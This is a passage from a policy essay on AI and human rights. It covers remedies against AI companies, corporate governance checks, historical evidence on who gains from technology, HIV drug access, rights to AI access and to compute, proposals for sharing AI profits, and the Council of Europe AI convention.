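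These conditions resemble the German case law. In the stadium case, the court based the club's duties partly on how much the ban limited the fan's participation in social life, and it mentioned monopoly as a possible ground in other cases. Giving reasons and a hearing remedies opacity and lack of review. The newspaper meets all four conditions at the distribution layer but may not meet the second at the model layer.

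The paper reviews existing research and does not measure how often concentration harms rights. Much of its evidence concerns data centres and workplaces, so it better supports the claim that companies can shift burdens onto others than the fear that they will silence critics. Marciniak also notes that the EU's Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law, and that not every business decision can be challenged under it. There are exceptions, such as a 2018 case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a job applicant could rely directly on the Charter's ban on religious discrimination in a claim against a private employer.

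### What an injured person can do

Four international or European instruments deal with companies and human rights, and they give an injured person very different powers.

The UN Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed the **UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights** in 2011. Under the Principles, states must protect people from abuse by companies, companies should respect human rights and check their own operations for harm, and victims should have access to a remedy. The Principles are soft law, meaning they are not legally binding, but an injured person can complain to the company, cite the Principles in public, and use whatever courts the state already provides. Shany calls the framework arguably under-effective. He adds that some major AI companies have adopted only very general human rights policies, and that these companies tend not to offer independent complaints bodies.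 A newspaper whose account was closed would therefore probably have to complain to the department that closed it.

**The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive** of 2024 turned some of the Principles into law by requiring large companies to find and address harm to human rights in their own operations and supply chains. As first adopted, it covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, and obliged every member state to let victims sue for damages. Amendments agreed in December 2025 raised the thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, postponed the duties to July 2029, and removed the EU-wide right to sue. An injured person will be able to complain to the company and ask a national regulator to investigate, but can claim compensation only where national law allows it. For foreign companies, only EU turnover counts, so a large American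 AI provider could be covered. The newspaper would have a harder time and would have to rely on a general clause, because the directive's list of specific abuses includes interference with privacy and freedom of thought but not with freedom of expression.

**Article 27 of the EU's AI Act** requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system affects fundamental rights before they first use it. It covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. They must identify the people at risk, plan human oversight, and send the results to a regulator. A woman refused a loan by a lender's software can complain to that regulator, but Article 27 gives her no right to see the assessment or to receive compensation. It doesn't help the newspaper, because closing a customer's account is not a high-risk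 use of AI. Such assessments are most useful before any harm has occurred, and Marciniak suggests using them more widely, whenever AI affects access to work, education, health care or information.

**The proposed treaty on business and human rights** would do the most for victims, but states have not agreed on a text after more than a decade of annual sessions. The drafts would oblige states to make companies legally liable for abuses and would let victims sue in a company's home country. The Human Rights Council voted to start negotiations in 2014, by 20 votes to 14 with 13 abstentions. The United States and the EU countries on the Council, where many of the largest companies are based, voted against.

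### Checks inside companies

If the law gives injured people so little protection, companies might limit their own power. Amodei warns that companies sometimes capture the state or start to behave like one, citing the East India Company. He thinks AI companies need more separation of power than is usual in business, and names Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as one way to provide it.

Anthropic describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a small group of people with no financial stake in the company who can choose a majority of its board. Investors normally elect the board, so this shifts real power from them to the trustees. Directors chosen by the trustees could replace the chief executive, or refuse to release a dangerous model even if it would be profitable.

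One criticism is that Anthropic designed the Trust. It wrote the trustees' powers, selected the first trustees, and included a provision that lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman argued that the Trust might be powerless, partly because Anthropic had not published how large that majority must be. Amodei can reply that the Trust is still a stronger check than most companies accept, and that the industry should explore structures that go further. Both points are fair, but outsiders can't judge how strong a check the Trust is without knowing how easily shareholders can change it.

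Formal power over a company can also be weak in practice. In November 2023 the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal right to dismiss him but could not run the company without its staff. Employees' leverage can help them stop a chief executive from doing harm, but here it helped him get his job back.

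The newspaper has a more basic problem, because the Trust exists to hold Anthropic to its mission, not to hear customers' complaints. Meta's Oversight Board is closer to what the newspaper needs. Users can appeal to it when Facebook or Instagram removes a post, and Meta has promised to follow its rulings on individual posts. In 2021 the board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but objected that it was indefinite, a penalty not in the company's rules. Meta pays for the board and decides which kinds of case it may hear, so it has the same weakness as the Trust. A legislature could reduce that weakness by requiring dominant AI companies to have an appeals body with powers set by law.

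### Whether companies should have human rights duties

In 2003 a UN expert body proposed rules that would have given companies many of the same duties as states. John Ruggie, the Harvard professor who later wrote the Guiding Principles, opposed them. He argued that companies are not democratic institutions, and that giving them the same duties as states across the full range of rights could weaken efforts to make governments answer to their own citizens.

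If companies had the same human rights duties as states, they would also have to decide how to balance competing rights and interests. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held that people can ask search engines to remove some results about them, unless the public's interest in the information outweighs their privacy. Google has since decided whether to remove millions of links. A politician's request to hide an old scandal goes first to a Google employee, who may never hear from the newspaper that reported it. If the AI provider had a general duty to protect human rights, it could likewise say that it had cut off the newspaper to protect someone's privacy, and the duty would make this justification sound more legitimate.

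However, the provider already decides who may use its service, whether or not human rights bind it. Duties to give reasons, hear the customer and accept review let someone else check that decision without making the provider settle what free speech requires. The objection is therefore strong against open-ended duties to promote or balance rights, but fairly weak against the procedural duties in the German cases, where judges, not the company, make the final decision. Judges have similar discretion under South Africa's constitution, which binds private parties only to the extent that a right suits their situation.

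Antitrust law avoids the objection because it concerns market power and requires no judgment about rights, but it may not help the newspaper much. In 1998 the EU's Court of Justice considered a complaint from Oscar Bronner, a small Austrian newspaper publisher, after a much larger rival refused him access to its home-delivery network. The court held that such a refusal is unlawful only if it would probably eliminate the applicant's competition, has no objective justification, and concerns a service with no real substitute. Bronner could have used the post or sold through kiosks. A newspaper that can still reach readers through its own website may lose for the same reason. American law leaves even dominant companies largely free to choose their customers.

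Antitrust is also slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge did not order remedies until September 2025. Antitrust would help the newspaper most by keeping enough providers in business beforehand that losing one did little harm. Marciniak considers it necessary but not sufficient, because several competing products may depend on the same cloud or chips. Antitrust can also take account of rights. In 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed the competition authority to stop Facebook from combining users' data without real consent, partly because many people depend on Facebook to take part in public debate.

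Ordinary regulation best fits the newspaper's problem. The European Media Freedom Act already requires very large online platforms to give news organisations reasons and 24 hours to reply before restricting their content for breaking platform rules. It was written for social networks and similar services, so it probably does not cover a company that sells access to AI models. A legislature could impose the same duty on any AI provider above a certain size, forbid it to drop a customer in retaliation for lawful criticism, and let the customer ask a court to restore the service quickly. Small providers could stay free to choose their customers, as the German sports club was.

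In the United States, such a law would be legally safer if it covered the newspaper's account but not the assistant's answers. Phone companies have long had to serve the public without unreasonable discrimination, a useful precedent for regulating the sale of access to a model. But in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which speech to present. A provider could argue that its assistant's choice of sources is an editorial decision, like a newspaper's choice of what to put on its front page.

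## Who gains from new technology, and the right to a share

A duty to treat customers fairly might get the newspaper its account back, but it would not give the newspaper's readers any of the AI provider's profits. Some economists have thought people need no special claim to such profits, because better machines raise output and higher output eventually raises wages. Others answer that workers shared in past gains only when they had the power to insist on it. Both sides argue most over the British Industrial Revolution.

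### British wages, 1780 to 1840

*Engels' pause*, by the economic historian Robert Allen (2009), compares what British workers produced with what they earned. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, but real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Most people who started work in 1780 would have died before wages began to keep up with output. Allen also estimated that labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth, while profits' share more than doubled.

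In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson give two reasons for the delay. The new machines mostly took over existing tasks and created few new ones, and workers had no power to claim a share of what the machines produced. Their 2024 paper, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, illustrates this with cotton. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work, and by about 1795 it took 300. Many spinners lost their work, but the cheap yarn created well-paid jobs for weavers, who used handlooms at home. Then factories adopted power looms, and no other trade was ready to employ the weavers. Their real wages fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820. Fewer than one man in ten could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively.

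The cotton trade is better evidence for the first reason than for the second. Weavers prospered in the 1790s and sank into poverty in the 1810s because demand for their work changed. They had no more political power when they prospered than when they were poor. Their lack of power mattered more afterwards, because Parliament refused them a minimum wage in 1808 and they could not vote its members out. Allen also explains the national pattern without reference to power. In his model, new technology raised the demand for capital, high profits paid for the investment, and wages rose once investment had caught up.

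Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, doubts that the national pattern was so unequal. Using newer data, he estimates that output per worker rose about 38% and finds that labour's share of national income did not fall (it was 56% in 1800 and 60% in 1860). Profits grew mostly at the expense of landowners. Workers' living standards still lagged, because cotton cloth and other exports became cheaper much faster than the things workers bought. Estimates of the rise in real wages between 1780 and 1840 range from 12% to 46.5%, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the higher ones.

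Nobody disputes the collapse in weavers' wages, so the period does show that a new technology can ruin several hundred thousand people while output grows. It is much weaker evidence that workers as a whole lost out because they lacked power. In Noahpinion's *Book review*, the economics blogger Noah Smith also points out that Chinese garment workers used descendants of the same looms while their wages soared, and that incomes in Bangladesh have tripled since 1990. China does not allow independent unions, so bargaining power cannot be necessary for wages to rise. Acemoglu and Johnson do accept that a fast-growing industry can raise wages. Smith also objects that their book defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives, which means that whoever gains from a technology must have had power.

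A better test would be a case where the technology stayed the same and control over it changed. A reviewer for CEPR, a Washington think tank, complains that Acemoglu and Johnson do not take their argument far enough, because companies, like ordinary people, rely on political power to secure the gains from technology. A patent, for example, is a government's promise to stop anyone else from making a product.

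### HIV medicines

From 1996, doctors could use a combination of three drugs to keep people with HIV alive. The companies that held the patents charged $10,000 to $15,000 a year per patient, far more than most African governments could pay.

TRIPS, a 1994 trade agreement, requires members of the World Trade Organization to grant 20-year patents, including on medicines. India had until 2005 to apply this rule to medicines, so its companies could legally copy them until then. In February 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a three-drug combination to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 a year. The patent holders then cut their own prices in Africa. By 2023 the Global Fund, which pays for medicines in poorer countries, could buy a newer and better combination for less than $45 a year.

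The drugs that Cipla sold for $350 were copies of existing ones, so the price fell because of competition, not a scientific advance. Governments had to fight for the right to make use of that competition. In 1997 South Africa passed a law that let it import cheaper medicines. Thirty-nine drug companies sued to block it, and the US government put trade pressure on South Africa. American activists heckled Vice-President Al Gore about this during his 1999 presidential campaign, and the pressure eased. In South Africa the Treatment Action Campaign, whose members included many people with HIV, joined the court case and organised marches. The companies withdrew in April 2001. That November the members of the World Trade Organization declared that TRIPS should not stop governments from protecting public health, and confirmed that a government may license other manufacturers to make a patented drug.

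Lower prices did not guarantee access to treatment in South Africa, where President Thabo Mbeki doubted that HIV caused AIDS. His government restricted nevirapine, which reduces the risk that a mother will pass HIV to her baby, even though the drug's maker had offered it free. The Treatment Action Campaign sued, and in 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to make the drug available, relying on the constitutional right of access to health care. Harvard researchers later estimated that the government's delays between 2000 and 2005 caused more than 330,000 deaths.

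The drug companies argued that without patents nobody would pay to develop the next medicine. This was a good argument for high prices in rich countries, where the companies earned most of their money, but a weak one in Africa, which accounted for about 1% of world drug sales.

Poor countries now wait less time for cheap copies of new drugs. In June 2025 American regulators approved lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV infection for six months, at a list price of about $28,000 a year. By September two Indian manufacturers had agreed to supply copies to 120 poorer countries from 2027 for about $40 a year. The licences exclude Brazil, Mexico, Argentina and Peru, although people in all four took part in a trial of the drug.

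### Who uses AI, and who pays for it

Unlike a pill, AI needs computing power every time someone uses it, but in both cases a few owners can decide who gets the best product and at what price. Recent figures cover use and investment by country and by income.

| Measure | Richer group | Poorer group |
|---|---|---|
| Working-age people using generative AI, second half of 2025 (Microsoft) | 24.7% in the "Global North" | 14.1% in the "Global South" |
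| Use of Claude compared with a country's share of the world's working-age people, 2025 (Anthropic) | Singapore, 4.6 times its share | Nigeria, 0.2 times its share |
| Venture capital for AI (World Bank, 2025) | 91% goes to high-income countries, which have 17% of the world's people | 9% |
| American teenagers using ChatGPT, 2025 (Pew Research Center) | 62% in households with $75,000 a year or more | 52% in households with less |

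The gap in use between countries is large but much smaller than the gap in investment, and it may close faster than earlier gaps did. OpenAI and academic economists found that by May 2025 ChatGPT was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest, although from a very low base. Price still matters, because a $20-a-month subscription costs $240 a year, more than a fifth of the average income in any country that the World Bank classed as low-income in 2025.

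Usage figures are a poor measure of who benefits from AI. Pew found that 14% of teenagers in the poorer households used Character.AI, which offers chats with invented characters, compared with 7% in the richer ones. A teenager who talks to an invented character and one who gets help with algebra both count as users. The figures also leave out people who don't use AI themselves but may still gain or lose from it, such as a patient whose doctor uses it to treat her or a translator who loses work to it.

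In one of the few studies to link AI use to pay, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard followed 25,000 Danish workers until 2024. They found that workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time, but only 3% to 7% of the value of that time reached them as higher pay. The data end before AI could do a day's work unaided, so both numbers may now be quite different.

The investment figures suggest who will collect the profits, but profits are only part of the gain. William Nordhaus, an American economist, estimated that innovators in the United States kept about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest reached consumers through lower prices. This is the strongest evidence that gains spread by themselves. But consumers gain this way only if they can afford the product, and in 2000 most Africans with HIV could not afford antiretroviral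 drugs.

### The right to science

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, note that Latin American delegates championed the clause because they saw access to science as a condition of economic development. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights turned this into a treaty right to "enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". It also protects the interests of authors in their scientific work, so it covers the interests on both sides of the dispute over HIV drugs.

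The UN committee that monitors the Covenant explained the right in its General Comment 25 of April 2020. The comment is soft law, but it is the most authoritative reading of the article. By "benefits" the committee means products such as vaccines, scientific knowledge itself, and the ability to think critically that comes from it. It also thinks that everyone has a right to take part in science. States should, among other things:

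- give everyone access, without discrimination, to the applications of science that are critical to health and other basic rights;
- direct public research money to the areas of greatest need;
- use the exceptions in trade rules, such as licensing other manufacturers, to keep essential medicines affordable;
- help poorer countries to develop and use science;
- regulate companies so that new technologies, including AI, do not deepen inequality.

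A South African with HIV in 2000 had a very strong claim under this reading, because she needed the drug to survive and it could be copied cheaply. A student who wants a better AI tutor has a weaker claim, because the state can teach her in other ways. Either would need another basis to demand a share of a drug or AI company's profits, since the article gives people a right to benefit from applications and does not mention income.

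### A right of access to AI systems

Shany builds on Article 15, which he calls "somewhat esoteric", to propose a right of access to AI systems that are reasonably available and that regulators have cleared for use. He also bases this right on the rights to health, education and work, and thinks the case for it will get stronger as societies rely more on AI.

Under his proposed right, AI should be affordable, easy to use and compatible with other systems. It should also be safe, effective and respectful of privacy, since access to a bad system does people little good. People should be able to choose between systems where several exist, and should help design them and decide how society uses them. Governments have already promised some of this in weaker terms. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members committed to making AI applications and computing power easier for developing countries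 to obtain.

For example, software can read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis in districts that have no radiologist, and the World Health Organization has recommended it since 2021. The right would oblige the government to take steps towards supplying the software, and rich countries to help. The government would not have to supply it at once, because Shany would let states realise the right progressively, like other economic and social rights. A government could also restrict access under the proportionality test, for instance to keep a model that is good at hacking away from the public.

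A separate right to AI has two weaknesses. It is vague about what counts as "reasonably available", so an official would struggle to recognise a breach. It could also distort priorities. About two billion people have no internet connection, and a clinic without reliable electricity needs a generator before it needs software. Article 15 and the right to health let a government choose the generator, but a right to AI might push it towards the software. The right is more useful for preventing unjustified exclusion, such as a public service that works only in the majority's language.

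### The right to compute

Some American legislators want a right that would require much less of the state. The proposed "right to compute" would let people own and use computing resources without government restriction. Montana's governor signed a Right to Compute Act on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), and MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) describes it as the first such law in any state.

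The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires a government that restricts the private use of computing for lawful purposes to show that the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. American courts reserve a test like this for the most serious restrictions on constitutional rights. The act covers rules made by counties and cities, including permits, and defines computational resources to include hardware, software, networks and infrastructure. Its listed compelling interests include stopping fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes, and preventing nuisances from data centres.

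The legislature presented the right as part of the state constitution's protection of property and expression, but the act is an ordinary statute. A later legislature can repeal it or make exceptions, but counties and cities cannot, so in practice the act limits local governments most.

The New Hampshire General Court's *Constitutional Amendment Concurrent Resolution 6* (2025) proposed a state constitutional right for individuals to use computation resources. It would also have banned discriminatory rates and other limits that unreasonably burden that right. A House committee voted 17 to 0 against the amendment, and the full House rejected it by voice vote on 7 January 2026, as LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) records.

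| Situation | Shany's right of access | Montana's right to compute |
|---|---|---|
| A clinic cannot afford software that reads X-rays | The state must take steps to provide it | No help |
| The state bans people from running AI models at home | The ban must pass the proportionality test | The ban must pass a stricter test |
| A company closes a customer's account | The state should protect access, but the right does not directly bind the company | No help |
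| A county pauses the building of data centres | Little relevance | The owner can challenge the pause |

### A dispute over a data centre

By August 2026, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause new data centres (Aton, *Coming to a county near you*, 2026). Hill County appears to have been the first county in Texas to do so. After a lawsuit, it withdrew the pause in June and adopted a checklist of requirements for developers (Goldenstein, *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*, 2026). Other rural counties nearby have also faced legal threats (Arauz Peña, *Rural North Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats*, 2026).

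Developers in Texas don't need a right to compute to win such disputes. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums* lists more familiar claims, such as that officials exceeded their powers or violated due process. These claims can fail. Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* reports that a federal judge dismissed a case partly because the developer was inconsistent about which property right it was claiming, though the developer may sue again.

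A right to compute would give developers another claim. Suppose a Montana county pauses all new data centres for a year to study their effect on wells, electricity bills and farmland. A company that wants to build one argues that a data centre is computing infrastructure and that the pause restricts its use. The county must then identify a compelling interest. Noise and damage to a neighbour's well could count, because the state's right-to-compute act mentions nuisances. Higher electricity bills and the loss of farmland are not nuisances in the traditional legal sense, so the county would have to persuade a judge that they are equally serious. It would also have to explain why the pause included quiet data centres that use little water.

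The act refers to restrictions that infringe "citizens'" rights to property and expression, so the county could argue that an out-of-state company is not a citizen or that a temporary building rule infringes neither right. A judge might agree, but the county would have to pay for a lawsuit to find out, and Hill County backed down when faced with a lawsuit even though its opponent had no right to compute to rely on. The company could easily afford the lawsuit. A farmer whose well runs low has no comparable new right. The right to compute is neutral on its face, but freedom from regulation is worth most to those who own most of what governments want to regulate.

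Defenders of the right to compute mainly have individuals in mind. The petition for *Congress and all State Legislatures to Propose the Right to Compute Amendment*, which has attracted few signatures, argues that computing helps people think as a printing press helps them speak. It claims that governments and large companies want to limit powerful AI to a trusted circle, which would inevitably abuse the advantage. It also cites countries that restrict encryption.

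The argument is persuasive for encryption and software that people run on their own machines. A government that could forbid either would have great power over dissidents, and existing free speech law may not cover every case. The argument is much less persuasive for the petition's main examples, the thresholds above which regulators apply extra rules to AI models. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ calculations during training. A powerful home graphics card does about 10¹⁴ calculations a second, so its owner would need more than 3,000 years to reach the threshold. Such rules apply to large companies, though a later rule against sharing the finished models would affect individuals directly.

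A narrower right could protect individuals without helping data centres. It would cover a person's freedom to own computers and run lawful software, including encryption, and would state that it does not affect rules on land, water, electricity or the companies that supply AI. New Hampshire's text came closer to this than Montana's because it gave the right to individuals. But its ban on discriminatory rates might have let a company argue that a higher electricity price for data centres burdened its customers' right to compute.

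### The case for globally beneficial technology

Neither a right of access nor a right to compute gives people a claim to the wealth that technology creates. In July 2026, Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued that advanced technology belongs to the world. They mean that every person has a moral claim to some material gain from it, whether or not they helped to build it.

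Gabriel and Kasirzadeh begin with the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s. The family kept them secret for more than three generations to protect its business, while mothers and babies died whom other doctors could have saved. By contrast, Volvo let every carmaker use its 1959 three-point seat belt for free, and the design has saved hundreds of thousands of lives.

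They offer five arguments and consider objections to each:

- People need technology to enjoy human rights such as health and education. This claim runs out once everyone's basic needs are met, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that AI is not yet essential to most rights.
- It is wrong to pass up a chance to do enormous good at little cost. Advanced AI is very expensive to build, but they reply that the cost is small compared with the possible benefit.
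- Life chances depend unfairly on place of birth. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a rich country. Critics doubt that unfairness creates duties for people who did not cause it.
- Inventors build on knowledge that humanity accumulated over centuries. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that people do not owe payment for benefits they receive passively, but AI companies actively collect public knowledge on an industrial scale.
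- Global trade rules and institutions work badly for the poor, and technology companies profit from them. Governments have the main duty to fix this, but when they fail, some of the duty passes to others who are able to help.

The argument from shared knowledge is the most specific to AI, because companies trained their models on what millions of people wrote. It seems to support paying people in proportion to what they contributed, which would leave little for a fisherman who has never been online. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can measure these contributions, so the practical solution is to share the gains widely.

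Together the arguments make a good case against anyone keeping all the benefits of a technology, but they do less to settle how much everyone else should get. The paper concludes that "something significant" is owed to all, that inventors may receive more, and that many methods would do, including free products, subsidies, ordinary sales at affordable prices, and a trust that distributes part of AI companies' profits. A company could claim that its free chatbot already meets this standard. The two philosophers would probably disagree, since they want actual benefits for everyone and doubt that markets alone can provide them, but they give no figure that would decide whether it does. They also treat the claim to benefit as separate from any claim to a say in governing the technology, so people without leverage over the owners would have to trust them to keep sharing the benefits.

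### Shares of income, capital and compute

In his June 2026 essay on AI policy, Amodei says AI may permanently reduce the demand for human work. He would first try to slow job losses, for instance with insurance that pays people who have to take lower-paid jobs. If that failed, he would give a large part of the workforce a long-term income, perhaps a universal basic income funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. He also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give everyone their own investments. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested in 2024 that people might instead receive a share of computing power, which they could use, sell or give away.

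The three proposals are easier to compare at the same cost. If the government spent $100 billion a year on any one of them, about 0.3% of US output, that would come to $294 a year for each of the country's 340 million people.

| Share | What $294 a year provides | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $294 in cash every year | It ends as soon as the government stops paying |
| Capital | An account worth about $3,700 after ten years and $9,700 after twenty, if investments earn 5% a year above inflation | It does little for someone who loses a job next year |
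| Compute | About 147 million tokens read and 29 million written by a mid-priced model, at $1 and $5 per million | Few people could use that much, and the models they want may cost more |

Cash is best for someone who needs help now. But after 17 years, each capital account could pay out 4% a year, or about $300, without shrinking, and the government could stop adding to it. The accounts would also rise in value if AI made companies more profitable, so account holders would gain from the change that threatened their wages. A compute share is the hardest to justify for individuals. It would produce about 22 million words a year, which would take almost 1,500 hours to read, so most people would want to sell it and would be better off with cash. Compute is more useful to universities, public hospitals and legal clinics, which could use large amounts of it.

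Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, which gives them a share of the returns on public capital. The money comes from a fund in which the state invests part of its oil income. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the next year the state's supreme court held that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. Accounts that people own individually would be harder to cut, though a government could still tax or seize them.

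The money could come from a levy on the electricity that data centres use. *The Case for a Data Center Dividend* (Heatmap News, 2026), by Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute, supports sharing data centres' gains. The institute campaigns for the bitcoin industry, which runs data centres of its own. A 500-megawatt data centre running at 80% of capacity uses about 3.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so a levy of one cent per kilowatt-hour would raise about $35 million a year, or $1,000 for each resident of a county of 35,000 people.

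The same levy on every data centre in the country would have raised about $1.8 billion in 2024, or little more than $5 per American. Raising $100 billion would have required a rate of about 55 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times what large users pay for electricity. A local dividend is a reasonable way to compensate neighbours for noise and building work, but a poor way to share the gains from AI with, say, a translator in another state. Amodei thinks public hostility to data centres largely reflects wider economic worries, which suggests that a tax on profits would address people's concerns more directly.

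If advanced technology belongs to the whole world, $100 billion of profits split equally among 8.2 billion people comes to about $12 each. Split among only the tenth of humanity living on less than $3 a day, it comes to about $122 each, which would raise their incomes by at least 11%. At the 2023 price of $45 a year per person, drugs for all 40.8 million people with HIV would cost about $1.8 billion a year, less than 2% of the fund. For someone with HIV who earns $3 a day, the right to buy a copied drug at that price is worth far more than a $12 share of the profits.

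## How rights are changed, and whether written rights restrain power

A right to buy cheap copies of a drug helps nobody until it becomes law, and the companies that would lose money can try to block it. How easily they succeed depends partly on who must agree to the change.

### Routes and thresholds

| Route | Whose agreement it needs | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment to the US Constitution | Normally two-thirds of both houses of Congress, then 38 of the 50 states | The same majorities |
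| Amendment to New Hampshire's constitution | 60% of each house, then two-thirds of the votes cast | The same majorities |
| Treaty | Every state that is to be bound | Any state, for itself, by withdrawing |
| Court interpretation | A majority of the judges, such as five US Supreme Court justices | Later judges |
| Soft law | Whichever body adopts it | Anyone, by ignoring it |

Thirteen states can block an amendment to the US Constitution, and the 13 smallest have less than 5% of the population. But in 1971 the states took 100 days to ratify the vote for 18-year-olds, the fastest ratification so far. They hurried because the Supreme Court had ruled that Congress could set the voting age for federal elections but not for state ones, so many states faced the cost of keeping two lists of voters. No amendment that Congress has proposed since then has been ratified. The most recent amendment,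 which delays changes to the pay of members of Congress until after an election, was ratified in 1992, but Congress had proposed it in 1789. States would have no similar administrative reason to hurry an amendment against mass surveillance, which Amodei has raised as a possibility.

State constitutions are easier to change. According to Ballotpedia's *New Hampshire Eliminate Office of Register of Probate Amendment (2026)*, the state's House voted 325 to 15 and its Senate 23 to 1 to send voters a proposal to abolish a minor county office. New Hampshire's proposed right to compute never reached voters. Minnesota's legislature needs only simple majorities to put an amendment on the ballot, but a majority of everyone who votes in the election must then approve it, so leaving the question blank counts as a no.

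Changing rights through the courts takes the fewest people. Five justices of the US Supreme Court extended the Fourth Amendment to phone location records in *Carpenter*, and five could reverse that. In 2022 the Court withdrew the constitutional right to abortion that it had recognised 49 years earlier.

### Chile's amendment and Chile's draft constitution

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and a year later its voters rejected a new constitution. The 2021 amendment was short, the Senate backed it unanimously, and it did not need a referendum. The 2022 draft had 388 articles. An elected convention wrote it after 78% of voters had asked for a new constitution, but about 62% voted against the text. It contained a long list of rights, but it would also have abolished the Senate and declared Chile a plurinational state, with separate justice systems for Indigenous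 peoples. Someone who liked the articles on health and housing could not vote for those alone. In December 2023 voters also rejected a second draft, written by a more conservative body.

This is some evidence for adding rights one at a time. The comparison is imperfect, because Chileans never voted on the 2021 amendment and might have rejected it too. The amendment also required very little of anyone powerful in Chile, and the bill that would put detailed duties on companies has stalled.

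### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The text of the Council of Europe (2024) convention requires each state that joins to:

- keep the use of AI consistent with its human rights obligations, and protect its courts, its elections and people's ability to form opinions freely;
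- adopt measures on dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability;
- make sure that people affected by an important AI system can get enough information to contest its decisions, and can complain to an authority;
- assess the risks of AI systems throughout their use, and consider banning uses that are incompatible with human rights;
- give an independent body the power and money to oversee all this.

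The duty on information would most help the woman whose welfare office stopped her benefit because of a computer score. But the convention requires remedies only "to the extent" that a state's other international obligations already do, so it mostly tells states how to carry out duties they already have. She also could not use the convention to take her case to an international court. States report to a conference of the parties and settle disputes among themselves by negotiation.

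The convention's coverage of private companies is weak. States must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but for other companies each state may either apply its principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply the principles, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU has promised to apply the principles through its AI Act, so the convention adds little to the protection EU law already gives a customer refused a phone contract there. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) argues that such unclear duties make the law less predictable, which matters more because private companies do so much AI work.

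The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Those activities must still comply with human rights law, so an intelligence agency that scores citizens remains bound by the right to privacy. But the agency is exempt from the new duties to document the system, assess its risks and submit to the oversight body. Without those records, assessments and oversight, people would find it hard to show that the agency had violated their privacy. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Council's Parliamentary Assembly wanted a narrower exemption and urged states to apply the convention fully to companies.

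The convention is not yet in force. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so four more signatories must ratify, at least three of them members. If they did so in mid-January 2027, the convention would take effect on 1 May.

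Some of the vagueness in the Council of Europe's AI convention was deliberate. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) describes a 2020 study that recommended broad principles because detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to join, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. Stoyanova also finds that negotiators lowered protection during the negotiations, partly by deciding to regulate companies only indirectly. The drafting group met in confidence, so outsiders cannot tell which governments wanted this. Stoyanova does not think abstract duties are necessarily weaker, and she expects the convention's principles to help courts interpret existing human rights.

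### Why Shany starts with soft law

Shany treats the convention as a warning about what a global treaty on AI would look like. The experts he consulted were only slightly more hopeful about adding AI protocols to regional human rights treaties.

A declaration avoids several of the obstacles to a treaty. It doesn't need the consent of every government, so a willing group can adopt one quickly. It can list the rights now and leave until later the argument about which court or committee would enforce them. Judges can use it immediately when they interpret old treaties. It also leaves the step of making the rights binding to elected bodies, as Shany wants.

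He relies on two precedents. Work on the Universal Declaration began during a world war, when international agreement seemed remote, and the two covenants followed. The Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights grew out of a framework John Ruggie presented in 2008 and influenced the EU's 2024 directive on large companies.

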